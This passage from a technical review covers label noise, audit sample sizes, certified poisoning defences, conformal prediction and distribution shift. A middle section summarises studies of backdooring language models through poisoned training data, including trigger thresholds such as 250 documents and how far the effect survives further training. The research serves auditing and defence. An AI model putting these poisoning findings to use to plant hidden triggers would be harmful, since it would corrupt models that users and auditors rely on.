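This gives *p* = 0.53, so "malignant" is the more likely answer even though most of the labels are "benign". Noise-correcting training applies the same adjustment to the model's predicted probabilities.

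With enough data, this kind of training converges to the classifier that would be best on clean data. As *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes, the result depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. If the clinic believed it mislabelled only 10% of malignant scans, it would calculate *p* as 0.47 and predict "benign".

The guarantee is useful because it can hold at error rates far above any certificate's budget. But it describes what happens as the data set grows without limit, so it gives no certified radius for a prediction based on 1,000 scans. It also assumes that errors follow the stated rates, and an adversary has no reason to keep to them.

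### When the error rates can be found

Nobody can work out the error rates from the recorded labels alone. The 45% in the example fits a true share of 53% with the clinic's error rates, but it also fits a true share of 45% with no errors. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that, in general, estimating both the error rates and the true probabilities requires a further assumption.

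According to *Dual T* (2020), the usual assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are records that certainly belong to one class. If a scan's features leave no doubt that it is malignant, any "benign" labels on scans like it must be errors, and their share is the error rate for malignant scans. This method works only if the error rate is the same throughout the class. If radiologists mislabel obvious tumours less often than faint ones, the anchor points give a rate that is too low.

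Other labels on the same record can also help estimate the error rates. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the fact that some labels tend to occur together, so a photograph tagged "boat" and "harbour" but not "water" probably has an error. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates the rates from noisy labels alone. It still assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and that records of a class are more likely to get that class's label than records of any other class are. When the rates vary from record to record, they cannot in general be identified without additional assumptions.

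The clinic can avoid much of this by paying experts to relabel a random sample. If they check 400 malignant scans and find that 20% had the wrong label, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. This estimate holds for malignant scans overall even if the errors cluster, but it doesn't show where.

### Tests with injected noise

Engineers can test a training method by flipping labels in clean data and measuring accuracy on clean test cases, but the result depends heavily on which labels they flip.

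Islam and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10. They degraded the images, for example by lowering the contrast, had four models label the degraded versions, and then trained new networks on the original images with these labels. In an older benchmark, imperfect models had labelled clean images instead. The table compares ordinary training with Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two methods designed for noisy labels.

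| Source of the label errors | Wrong labels | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Co-Teaching | Accuracy, DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models, clean images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low-contrast images | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Images with random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on the records that the other fits most easily. The method assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. Pixel noise made the four models call many different animals and vehicles "frog", and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. Consistent errors like these are easy to learn, so Co-Teaching can keep them and discard correct labels.

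At error rates of about 10% and 20%, the benchmarks gave similar results, so a test at those rates would not have exposed the weakness. The experiment is limited because it covered only CIFAR-10 and because the choice of labelling models affects which errors accumulate.

Human errors make a more realistic test. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 training images with new labels from human annotators. In one version, about 18% of the labels are wrong, or roughly 9,000, which is 23 times Levine and Feizi's budget of 392. Because the original labels are also available, researchers can measure how well a method handles these errors.

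Even passing a test on human labeling errors shows robustness only to errors like those in the test. Another group of annotators may confuse different classes, and an adversary can choose errors that no benchmark contains. Test accuracy may not reveal deliberate faults. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipped labels visibly lowered accuracy, but attacks using hidden triggers changed accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.2 percentage points while succeeding at least 96% of the time.

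### Wrong labels in the test set

The test labels can be wrong too. In a two-class task, suppose a model is right 97% of the time and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. The model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923

or 92.3%. If the acceptance criterion is 95%, this model fails although its true accuracy is higher. A perfect model would score only 95%.

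Label errors that aren't random can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a two-class model is right 97% of the time and 5% of the test labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 98% if all its mistakes fall on mislabeled cases and 92% if none do. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes exactly would score 100% while being right 95% of the time. Certified accuracy has the same problem because it counts only predictions that match the test labels. The certified radius of a prediction is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the test label.

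In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) published what they described as the first systematic audit of label errors in widely used test sets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged case, except in two very large data sets, where workers reviewed only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

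| Test set | Flagged labels | Confirmed wrong | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet validation set (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |

Across all ten data sets, the label error rate averaged at least 3.3%. These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the labels that the program hadn't flagged. On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong, so deleting every flagged record would have removed many good ones.

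Correcting the labels didn't change how the models ranked on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks were right less often than smaller ones and matched the original wrong labels more often. Choosing models by measured accuracy can therefore favour those that repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### How many records to inspect

Flagging suspicious labels is an efficient way to find errors, but it doesn't limit how many remain. A random sample does. If an auditor inspects a random fraction *f* of the records, each bad record escapes inspection with probability 1 − *f*. If there are *D* bad records, they all escape with a probability of about

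(1 − *f*)^*D*

To rule out ten or more bad records with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 5% when *D* is 10. That requires *f* to be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 0.259. In a set of 50,000 records, the auditor must inspect about 12,900 and find no bad ones. If there are more than ten bad records, a clean sample is even less likely.

The 95% means that when ten or more records are bad, the procedure wrongly passes the data at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a data set that passes has a 95% chance of containing fewer than ten bad records.

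| Bad records to rule out, among 50,000 | Records to inspect, with none bad |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 47,500 |
| 5 or more | 22,500 |
| 10 or more | 12,900 |
| 100 or more | 1,480 |
| 393 or more | 380 |

Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 budgets are nine inserted records, four altered records or 392 flipped labels. To support one of these budgets, an auditor would have to show that the number of bad records doesn't exceed it. The certificate for insertions also covers deletions, but an auditor can't find deleted records by inspecting the data that remains.

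Requiring a sample with no wrong labels is impractical when the budget is large. If CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong as often as its test labels, about 270 are wrong, which is within the budget of 392. But a sample of 380 would contain at least one wrong label 87% of the time, so the audit would fail that often. A larger sample can allow some errors. If the auditor inspects 5,000 labels and finds 27 wrong, the training set has at most about 370 wrong labels, with 95% confidence.

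Ruling out a given number of bad records requires a larger sample in a larger data set, but ruling out a given error rate takes about the same sample in any large data set. If an auditor checks about 300 records and finds no errors, that rules out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out ten bad records at the same confidence level requires checking 26% of the data and finding no errors, which means 259,000 records in a set of one million. A fixed quota, which some official rules use, can fall well short of this. If an auditor inspects 5% of the records and finds no errors, the data set could still contain up to 58 bad records at this confidence level.

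### Faults that inspectors miss

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every bad record they see. If they have an 80% chance of recognising each one, ruling out ten bad records among 50,000 requires inspecting about 16,200 records instead of 12,900. If the chance is below 26%, even inspecting every record once isn't enough. The sample must also be random and unpredictable, since an adversary who knows which records the inspectors will check can corrupt the others.

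Wrong labels can be hard to recognise. Northcutt and colleagues found cases where all five reviewers agreed on a wrong correction. Small changes to features are even harder to recognise. *RPP* (2026) describes a certified detector of poisoned records that is guaranteed to detect an alteration only when it is larger than a calculated threshold.

Some bad records show no fault on inspection. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied such records in the fine-tuning of language models. A model trained on 5,000 of them alone never showed the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers added 100,000 clean records to the same 5,000, the behaviour appeared in 72% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. An auditor who tested a supplier's batch by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless. The effect disappeared when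 there were too few bad records, however many clean ones the researchers added.

### A nearly constant number of documents

Audits often limit the percentage of bad records, but a larger data set may not dilute their effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents.

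The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned records mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 records to 100,000.

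A percentage limit can therefore miss an attack of this size. If all documents in the largest training set were as long as the malicious ones, there would be about 155 million of them. Inspecting about 3,000 documents and finding them all clean would rule out a bad share of 0.1%, but just under 155,000 bad documents could remain, roughly 600 times the number that sufficed. Ruling out 250 or more bad documents would require a clean sample of 1.2% of the collection, or about 1.8 million documents. For the 600-million-parameter model, the sample would be about 85,000 documents. Certificates already express the corruption budget as a count, which is the right unit.

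The study was narrow. Anthropic itself stressed that it used simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the largest model was much smaller than the leading ones, and that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

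Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that the effects of corrupted pretraining data could survive further training on clean data and were stronger in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models retained less of the effect. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two experiments planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, so neither settles what would happen in a leading model.

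*SilentCall* (2026), a partial replication, supports the emphasis on counts but found a different threshold. In its 161 fine-tuning runs, the planted behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 bad records, even when nearly half the data were bad, and became common from about 1,000. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady pattern across model sizes. One kind of planted behaviour worked almost every time in models with one and four billion parameters but only 2% to 15% of the time in one with eight billion. An auditor therefore can't treat 250 bad documents as a universal threshold or assume that fewer are safe.

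*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a possible explanation based on a simplified network. If the share of bad records falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect in a linear model, but only about three times as strong in a network that learns its own features. Estimates based on linear models can therefore understate the risk. The trigger still has to get stronger as the share falls, so the theory doesn't by itself explain a constant number of bad records.

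The percentage of corrupt training data is still useful for estimating general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when part of its training text is corrupt. The loss follows a power law in the corrupted share, with an exponent that depends on the model and the length of training. An auditor concerned about overall quality can therefore estimate the corrupted share from a modest sample, but that sample is unlikely to reveal a few hundred documents aimed at one behaviour.

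## What a small sample can certify

Even if none of a clinic's 100 scans is corrupted or mislabeled, the clinic may have too few to train a model well, and it has too few to find out how often the model is wrong. These needs compete because the clinic can't train the model on scans it sets aside for testing.

### A test without failures

If a model's true error rate is *p*, it gets *m* independent test cases all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the *p* that makes this probability 5%, since a model with a higher error rate would get a perfect score even less often:

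*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*) ≈ 3/*m*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/*m* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With ten cases, 3/*m* gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that exact limits are not difficult to compute.

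If the clinic's model gets all 300 test scans right, its error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But if only 60 of those scans are malignant, the error rate on malignant scans could be as high as 4.9%. If one patient in 50 has a malignant tumour, the clinic would have to scan about 3,000 patients to collect those 60. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million test cases without an error.

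One error among the 300 scans raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. The cases must also be independent, so ten scans of the same tumour can't count as ten cases. And the limit applies only to a model chosen before the test. Suppose 20 candidate models each have a true error rate of 1.5%, and the clinic tests each on 300 fresh scans. Each model has about a 1% chance of a perfect score, but there is a 19% chance that at least one will get one. A clinic that picked that model would wrongly conclude that its error rate was below 1%.

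### Error limits from the training data

PAC-Bayes bounds give an upper limit on a model's error rate without setting aside any test cases. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over models, called the prior. Training replaces it with a second distribution, the posterior, which favours models that fit the data. The bound combines the posterior's training error with its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. A large divergence makes the training error less reliable, because the models may have memorised the training data.

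García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from a standard version of the bound. When the training error is zero and the engineer wants 95% confidence, it simplifies to

true error ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(40√*n*))/*n*)

where *n* is the number of training records. With 100 records, the limit is 5.8% if training hasn't moved the distribution at all, 10% if the KL divergence is 5, and 43% if it is 50. A perfect score on 100 fresh test cases would give a limit of 3.0%.

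Researchers call these limits risk certificates. They don't cover corrupted data, because they assume that the training records are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system handles in use. The certificates apply to a randomised classifier, which draws a new model from the posterior for each case.

Neural networks have so many parameters that the KL divergence is usually large. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a network on MNIST. Its randomised version got 16.3% of test images wrong, and the certified limit was 33.5%. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, their best limit was 73.8%. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a limit of 8.8% for a network with 4.2 million parameters that got 0.82% of MNIST test images wrong. Even if that result holds up, it is much looser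 than the limit of about 1% that the 10,000 test images give on their own.

The bounds become more useful when training adjusts only a few numbers. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) averaged the parameters of seven versions of an image network that others had trained for different tasks. They used 100 labelled images of a new task only to choose each network's weight in the average.

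| New task | Test error | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| House numbers | 34.0% | 54.1% |
| Satellite images | 34.1% | 61.3% |
| Textures | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 77.6% |

These are the five tasks, out of eight, on which merging worked. Few clinics would accept a model because of such limits, but earlier methods gave no limit below 100% for large networks trained on so few records. When Kim and colleagues let the weights differ from layer to layer, the test error on MNIST fell to 11.3%, but the formula gave a useless limit of more than 200%. They then used half of the images to choose the prior and the other half to compute the limit, which fell to 30.9%, with a test error of 11.7%.

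Using half the data for the prior is similar to an ordinary train-test split. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that the two approaches become equivalent on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, because training barely moves the distribution after the prior is set. Kim and colleagues found that their method usually gave tighter limits than training on half the images and testing on the rest. But they describe the test limit as a Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact binomial calculation behind the 3/*m* rule.

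In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied artificial tasks with 30 to 60 records, tuning both the learning methods and the bounds to get the lowest possible limits on the error rate. PAC-Bayes gave slightly lower limits than the Chernoff bound, but the exact test calculation gave the lowest. It did best with 40% of the records used for training and 60% for testing, but the model trained on that 40% had roughly double the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes model, which had learned from all the records. With so little data, the method that certifies the lowest error rate may not produce the most accurate model.

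### Sets of answers from a few calibration records

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The engineer sets aside some patient records for calibration and scores each by how badly the model's output fits its true label. With 19 calibration records, the threshold for 90% is the 18th smallest score. A new patient's set contains every label that scores no higher than this threshold. If she comes from the same population, her true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when combined with the 19 calibration scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18, which would put the true label in her set.

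This guarantee holds for any number of calibration records, but it controls only the average coverage over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). Coverage is the share of patients whose prediction set contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of coverage around its average. With 19 records, about one calibration set in 12 leads to coverage below 80%. With 1,000 records, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

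*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) therefore questions a common claim that conformal prediction suits small medical data sets. The clinic can get a firmer guarantee from its 19 records by using the largest score as the threshold. Coverage is then at least 85% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a test without failures. However, this makes the prediction sets larger, so they tell the doctor less.

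Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in a subgroup. If coverage is 95% for nine patients in ten and 45% for the rest, the average is still 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual would give intervals of infinite average length. A clinic can calibrate separately for a few large subgroups, but each needs its own calibration records. With 60 records from a subgroup, the standard deviation of its coverage is about four percentage points.

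Corrupted calibration records also weaken the guarantee. If a random 5% of calibration records come from another source, *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) notes that the guarantee applies to new cases from the same mixture, not to clean cases alone. At worst, every miss falls on a clean case, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the permitted miss rate for clean cases rises from 10% to 10%/0.95, or about 10.5%.

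An adversary who can choose which records to corrupt does far more damage. With 19 calibration records and the 18th smallest score as the threshold, two corrupted records with enormous scores raise the threshold so high that every prediction set contains every label. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a defense that splits the calibration records into separate groups, builds a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that appear in most of the sets. This is another partition vote, and it leaves even fewer calibration records for each set.

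Ordinary labeling errors usually make the sets larger than necessary, according to *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), so coverage on clean labels stays above the target. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that coverage can also fall below the target, depending on how the noise changes the scores. If the clinic knows the rate of label errors, it can correct the threshold with the method in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), which assumes that errors depend only on the true label.

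### A few records that reverse a conclusion

Even in a large sample, the result may depend on a handful of records. Suppose a treatment shortens hospital stays by an average of 0.1 days among 1,000 patients, or 100 days in total, and two of the stays were shortened by 60 days each. Without those two patients, the other stays are 20 days longer in total, and the treatment appears to lengthen stays.

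With a simple average, an auditor can find the worst records by sorting. In a regression the records interact, so the auditor would have to try far too many combinations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) avoid this search in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* by estimating each record's influence, meaning how fast the result changes as the record's weight shrinks. They rank the records by influence and add up the largest values until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from prominent economics studies, even when the standard errors were small.

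The auditor then repeats the analysis without the suspect records. If the conclusion reverses, that proves it is fragile. If the method finds no such records, a more damaging group may still exist, because adding up influences is an approximation. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to genetic data, notes that the approximation works best when the group is small. The method can also miss records that mask one another. If two nearly identical outliers strongly affect the slope of a regression line, removing either one changes little, but removing both may change a lot.

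To prove that a conclusion is robust, the auditor needs an upper limit on the damage that any possible removal could do. Later certificates for deleted records, such as Sosnin and colleagues' enclosures, provide this limit for model predictions. The enclosures are loose, so they may fail to certify a robust prediction, while the influence method may miss a fragile conclusion. If an auditor uses both, the number of removals needed to reverse the result lies between the two answers.

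### Errors that more data cannot remove

Robust statistics studies estimates from partly corrupted data, and one of its basic problems shows how scarcity and corruption combine. Suppose that each record contains *d* independent measurements, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and the task is to estimate their means. If an adversary has corrupted a fraction *e* of the *n* records, the smallest achievable error is of the order of

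*e* + √(*d*/*n*)

The error here is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true means. The second term comes from scarce data. The estimated mean of each measurement is typically off by about 1/√*n*, and combining these *d* errors gives a distance of about √(*d*/*n*). The table shows both terms, without constant factors, for 100 measurements per record and 5% corruption.

| Records | Error from scarcity | Error from corruption | Total |
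|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With 100 records, the clinic gains far more by collecting data than by cleaning it. With a million, only cleaning helps much.

The corruption term remains because the adversary can make one distribution look like another. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, prove that this requires changing, on average, a share of the records equal to the total variation distance between the distributions. For two of these normal distributions with means 0.125 apart, that distance is about 5%. An adversary who can change 5% of the records can therefore hide which mean is the true one, however many records there are. The clinic's estimate will be at least 0.06 away from one of the two means.

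Reaching the smallest achievable error also requires the right estimator. A single extreme record can move an ordinary average any distance. Taking the median of each measurement separately limits the error to about *e* per measurement, but over 100 measurements these errors can add up to ten times *e*, or 0.5. Better estimators must use all the measurements together, which takes more computation.

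In conformal prediction, *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) bounds the effect of corrupted calibration data on the length of prediction intervals. Here too, one part of the bound shrinks as calibration records accumulate, while another is proportional to the share of corrupted records, so more records don't reduce it.

### A guarantee for average accuracy

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) applies a worst-case limit to classifiers. An adversary adds poisoned records equal in number to a fraction *e* of the clean records. The defender deletes outliers, such as records far from the average of their class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The guarantee limits the classifier's average loss on new cases. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the guarantee also limits the error rate.

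For any fixed classifier, the most harmful poison is a single point, the allowed record with the highest loss, repeated as often as the budget permits. The worst average loss is therefore at most

average loss on clean records + *e* × highest loss of any allowed record

If the clean average is 0.05, the highest loss is 2 and *e* is 3%, the limit is 0.11. The method searches for the classifier with the lowest limit. It collects the most harmful point for each classifier it tries, and together these points form an actual attack. If the attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is tight.

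Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a defender assumed to know the true average of each class. With 30% poisoned records added, the certified error was at most 7% for telling the digits one and seven apart and 10% for telling photographs of dogs and fish apart. But on film reviews, an attack with only 3% poisoned records raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, which let the adversary do more harm without creating outliers.

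A real defender has to estimate the class averages from poisoned data. With averages estimated this way, the guarantee for the two image tasks held for at most 5% poisoned records. With 30% poisoned records, an attack shifted the averages enough to evade the outlier filter and raised the error on the digits to 40%.

The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that deleting outliers has little effect on the clean data and that the average loss on the clean training records is close to the loss on new cases. The second assumption requires a large data set, so the guarantee is weakest where data are scarce.

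### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Suppose even the best learner needs *s* clean records to classify a particular case reliably. Wang and colleagues' Lethal Dose Conjecture holds that, with a training set of *N* records, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*s* inserted or deleted records, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 training records, the limit would be around 100 bad records for a case that takes 500 to learn, and around ten for one that takes 5,000. A training set only just large enough to learn a case could therefore tolerate almost no corruption.

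Intuitively, if *N*/*s* of the *N* training records are bad, a random sample of *s* records contains one bad record on average, so a learner can rarely get enough clean data. The limit differs from case to case. In MNIST, for example, a one is easier to learn than an eight, so it should also be harder to attack.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two idealised tasks. In the first, the records are already grouped, and the learner only has to match *k* groups to *k* labels. In the second, *m* inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner must memorise each label. Learning a case takes a number of records proportional to *k* in the first task and *m* in the second, and corrupting a share of the data proportional to 1/*k* or 1/*m* respectively defeats every defence. The proofs exclude learners that favour particular labels regardless of the data, such as one that always answers "cat".

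The result for classes with normal distributions is less complete. It gives only a minimum for the number of clean records a learner needs, and the real number can be much larger. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, identifying the more common side with 95% confidence takes nearly 7,000 flips. The conjecture therefore suggests that a record of a million flips could tolerate around 150 changes, but an adversary would have to change about 10,000 results to bring heads and tails level. This gap grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so a constant factor can't explain it. The conjecture seems too pessimistic for tasks where even clean labels are close to random.

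Experiments on image data support the idea that learners that need less data make better defences. Wang and colleagues trained the base models of a partition vote on automatically altered copies of their images, a standard way to learn more from few examples. These models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs. Wang and colleagues could then split the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the certified budgets on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy. The experiments didn't test whether a different kind of defence could exceed the proposed limit.

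*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because it lets the adversary corrupt the training data differently for each test case. Certificates computed separately for each test case allow the same thing.

The conjecture limits what the best possible defence could achieve, and it lets the number of malicious documents such a defence could tolerate grow with the training set. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models at every size of training set, because those models had no such defence. Adding clean data makes more robustness possible, but ordinary training may not provide it.

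## How training-data certificates relate to distribution shift

The guarantees of average accuracy described so far don't hold under distribution shift. A training-data certificate applies to a fixed test case as the training set varies, whereas researchers who study shift keep the trained model fixed and vary the distribution of test cases.

*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) treats training-data corruption and distribution shift as games against an adversary that differ in when the adversary acts. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data before training, while in distributionally robust optimisation, a major mathematical approach to shift, it changes the distribution after training.

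### How much a shift can add to the error rate

The basic limit comes from total variation distance, which caps the change in the probability of any event. "The model gets this case wrong" is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance:

error in use ≤ test error + total variation distance

If the test error is 10% and the distance is 0.15, the error in use can be as high as 25%. This happens if the shift replaces 15% of the cases, all of which the model got right, with cases it gets wrong. The distributions cover both scans and their true labels, so the distance must also include any change in the correct label for a given kind of scan. The 10% must be the true error rate on the test distribution, so a clinic with few test scans should use an upper limit on the error instead of the measured figure.

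Certified accuracy needs the same correction because it is also the probability of an event, namely that the model gets a case right and one label flip can't change that. If certified accuracy is 70% at a budget of one flip, a distance of 0.15 could reduce it to 55%. The certificate for each prediction still holds, since its proof doesn't depend on where the case came from, but the clinic may see fewer cases with certificates.

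Real shifts often do less harm than the limit allows. In the earlier example, the share of patients over 70 rises from 30% to 50%, which gives a distance of 0.2 if nothing else changes. If the model is wrong on 24% of scans from these patients and 4% of other scans, its error rises from 10% to 14%. The limit is 30%, because the distance alone doesn't rule out the model getting every additional case wrong.

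A training-data certificate would cover the shift itself if it proved that a model trained on data from the new distribution would give the same answer. For a distance of 0.15 between the two distributions, it would have to cover changes to about 15% of the records, or 7,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Levine and Feizi's budget of four altered images corresponds to a distance of 0.00008.

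### Contaminated training data as a shift

The two fields overlap when the received data come from a contaminated distribution. The clinic trains and tests its model on that distribution, but the patients it will treat come from the clean one, so the shift is from contaminated to clean data.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes several models of contamination. In Huber's model, the data are a mixture, such as 95% clean cases and 5% cases from any other source. If a trained model's error on held-out cases from this mixture is 10%, its error on clean cases is at most about 10.5%, by the same calculation as for contaminated calibration records.

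Other contamination models allow any distribution within a fixed total variation distance, such as 0.05, of the clean one. Contamination can then also remove the clean cases that the predictor is most likely to get wrong, so the error on clean cases could be as high as 15%. An adversary who chooses which records to replace can therefore hide more errors than one who only mixes in records from elsewhere.

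*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes between drawing samples from a contaminated distribution and a stronger attack, in which the adversary alters the samples after seeing them. Certificates with a corruption budget assume the stronger attack. Unlike the shift limit, these certificates don't bound how often the trained model is wrong.

### A tighter limit for rare errors

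Total variation distance gives a poor limit for accurate models, because a distance of 0.2 allows an error rate of 1% to become 21%. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use Hellinger distance instead, which belongs to the *f*-divergence family. For groups that make up shares *p*₁, *p*₂, … of one distribution and *q*₁, *q*₂, … of another, it is

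*H* = √(1 − √(*p*₁*q*₁) − √(*p*₂*q*₂) − …)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. When the share of patients over 70 rises from 30% to 50%, *H* is 0.145. If the test error is *e*, Weber and colleagues prove that the error in use is at most

*e* + 2(1 − *H*²)√(*s* *e*(1 − *e*)) + *s*(1 − 2*e*), where *s* = *H*²(2 − *H*²)

provided that *H*² is no more than 1 − √*e*. The table applies both limits to the change in the patients' ages.

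| Test error | Limit from total variation distance (0.2) | Limit from Hellinger distance (0.145) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 9% |
| 5% | 25% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 39% |

The Hellinger limit is much lower when errors are rare, but both limits are 50% for the certified accuracy of 70%, where 30% of cases lack a certified correct answer.

The proof requires only the mean and variance of the loss on the original distribution, and an upper limit on the loss. It doesn't depend on the model's internals, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to large image networks on ImageNet. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence. They tested 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and for a set of reviews, and the measured errors stayed within the certified limits, usually with a clear gap. The gap is partly because the certificate covers every shift of a given size,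 not only changes in class frequencies.

The limit can equal the actual error. In one test, a network learned to separate low digits from high ones by their colour, and the researchers then reversed the colours in some of the images. If such a network makes no errors on the original colours and is always wrong on reversed ones, reversing 10% of the images produces a 10% error, matching the formula. When all the colours are reversed, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee.

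### Training for the worst distribution

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, while distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of that data. Researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the cases in one distribution must be moved to match the other.

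Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make this practical by charging the adversary for each move. For every training record, the method finds the change that raises the loss most after subtracting a penalty, γ times the cost of the change. It then trains on the changed records. If ρ is the largest Wasserstein distance that the certificate should cover, then with high probability

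worst average loss ≤ γρ + average penalised loss + allowance for sampling error

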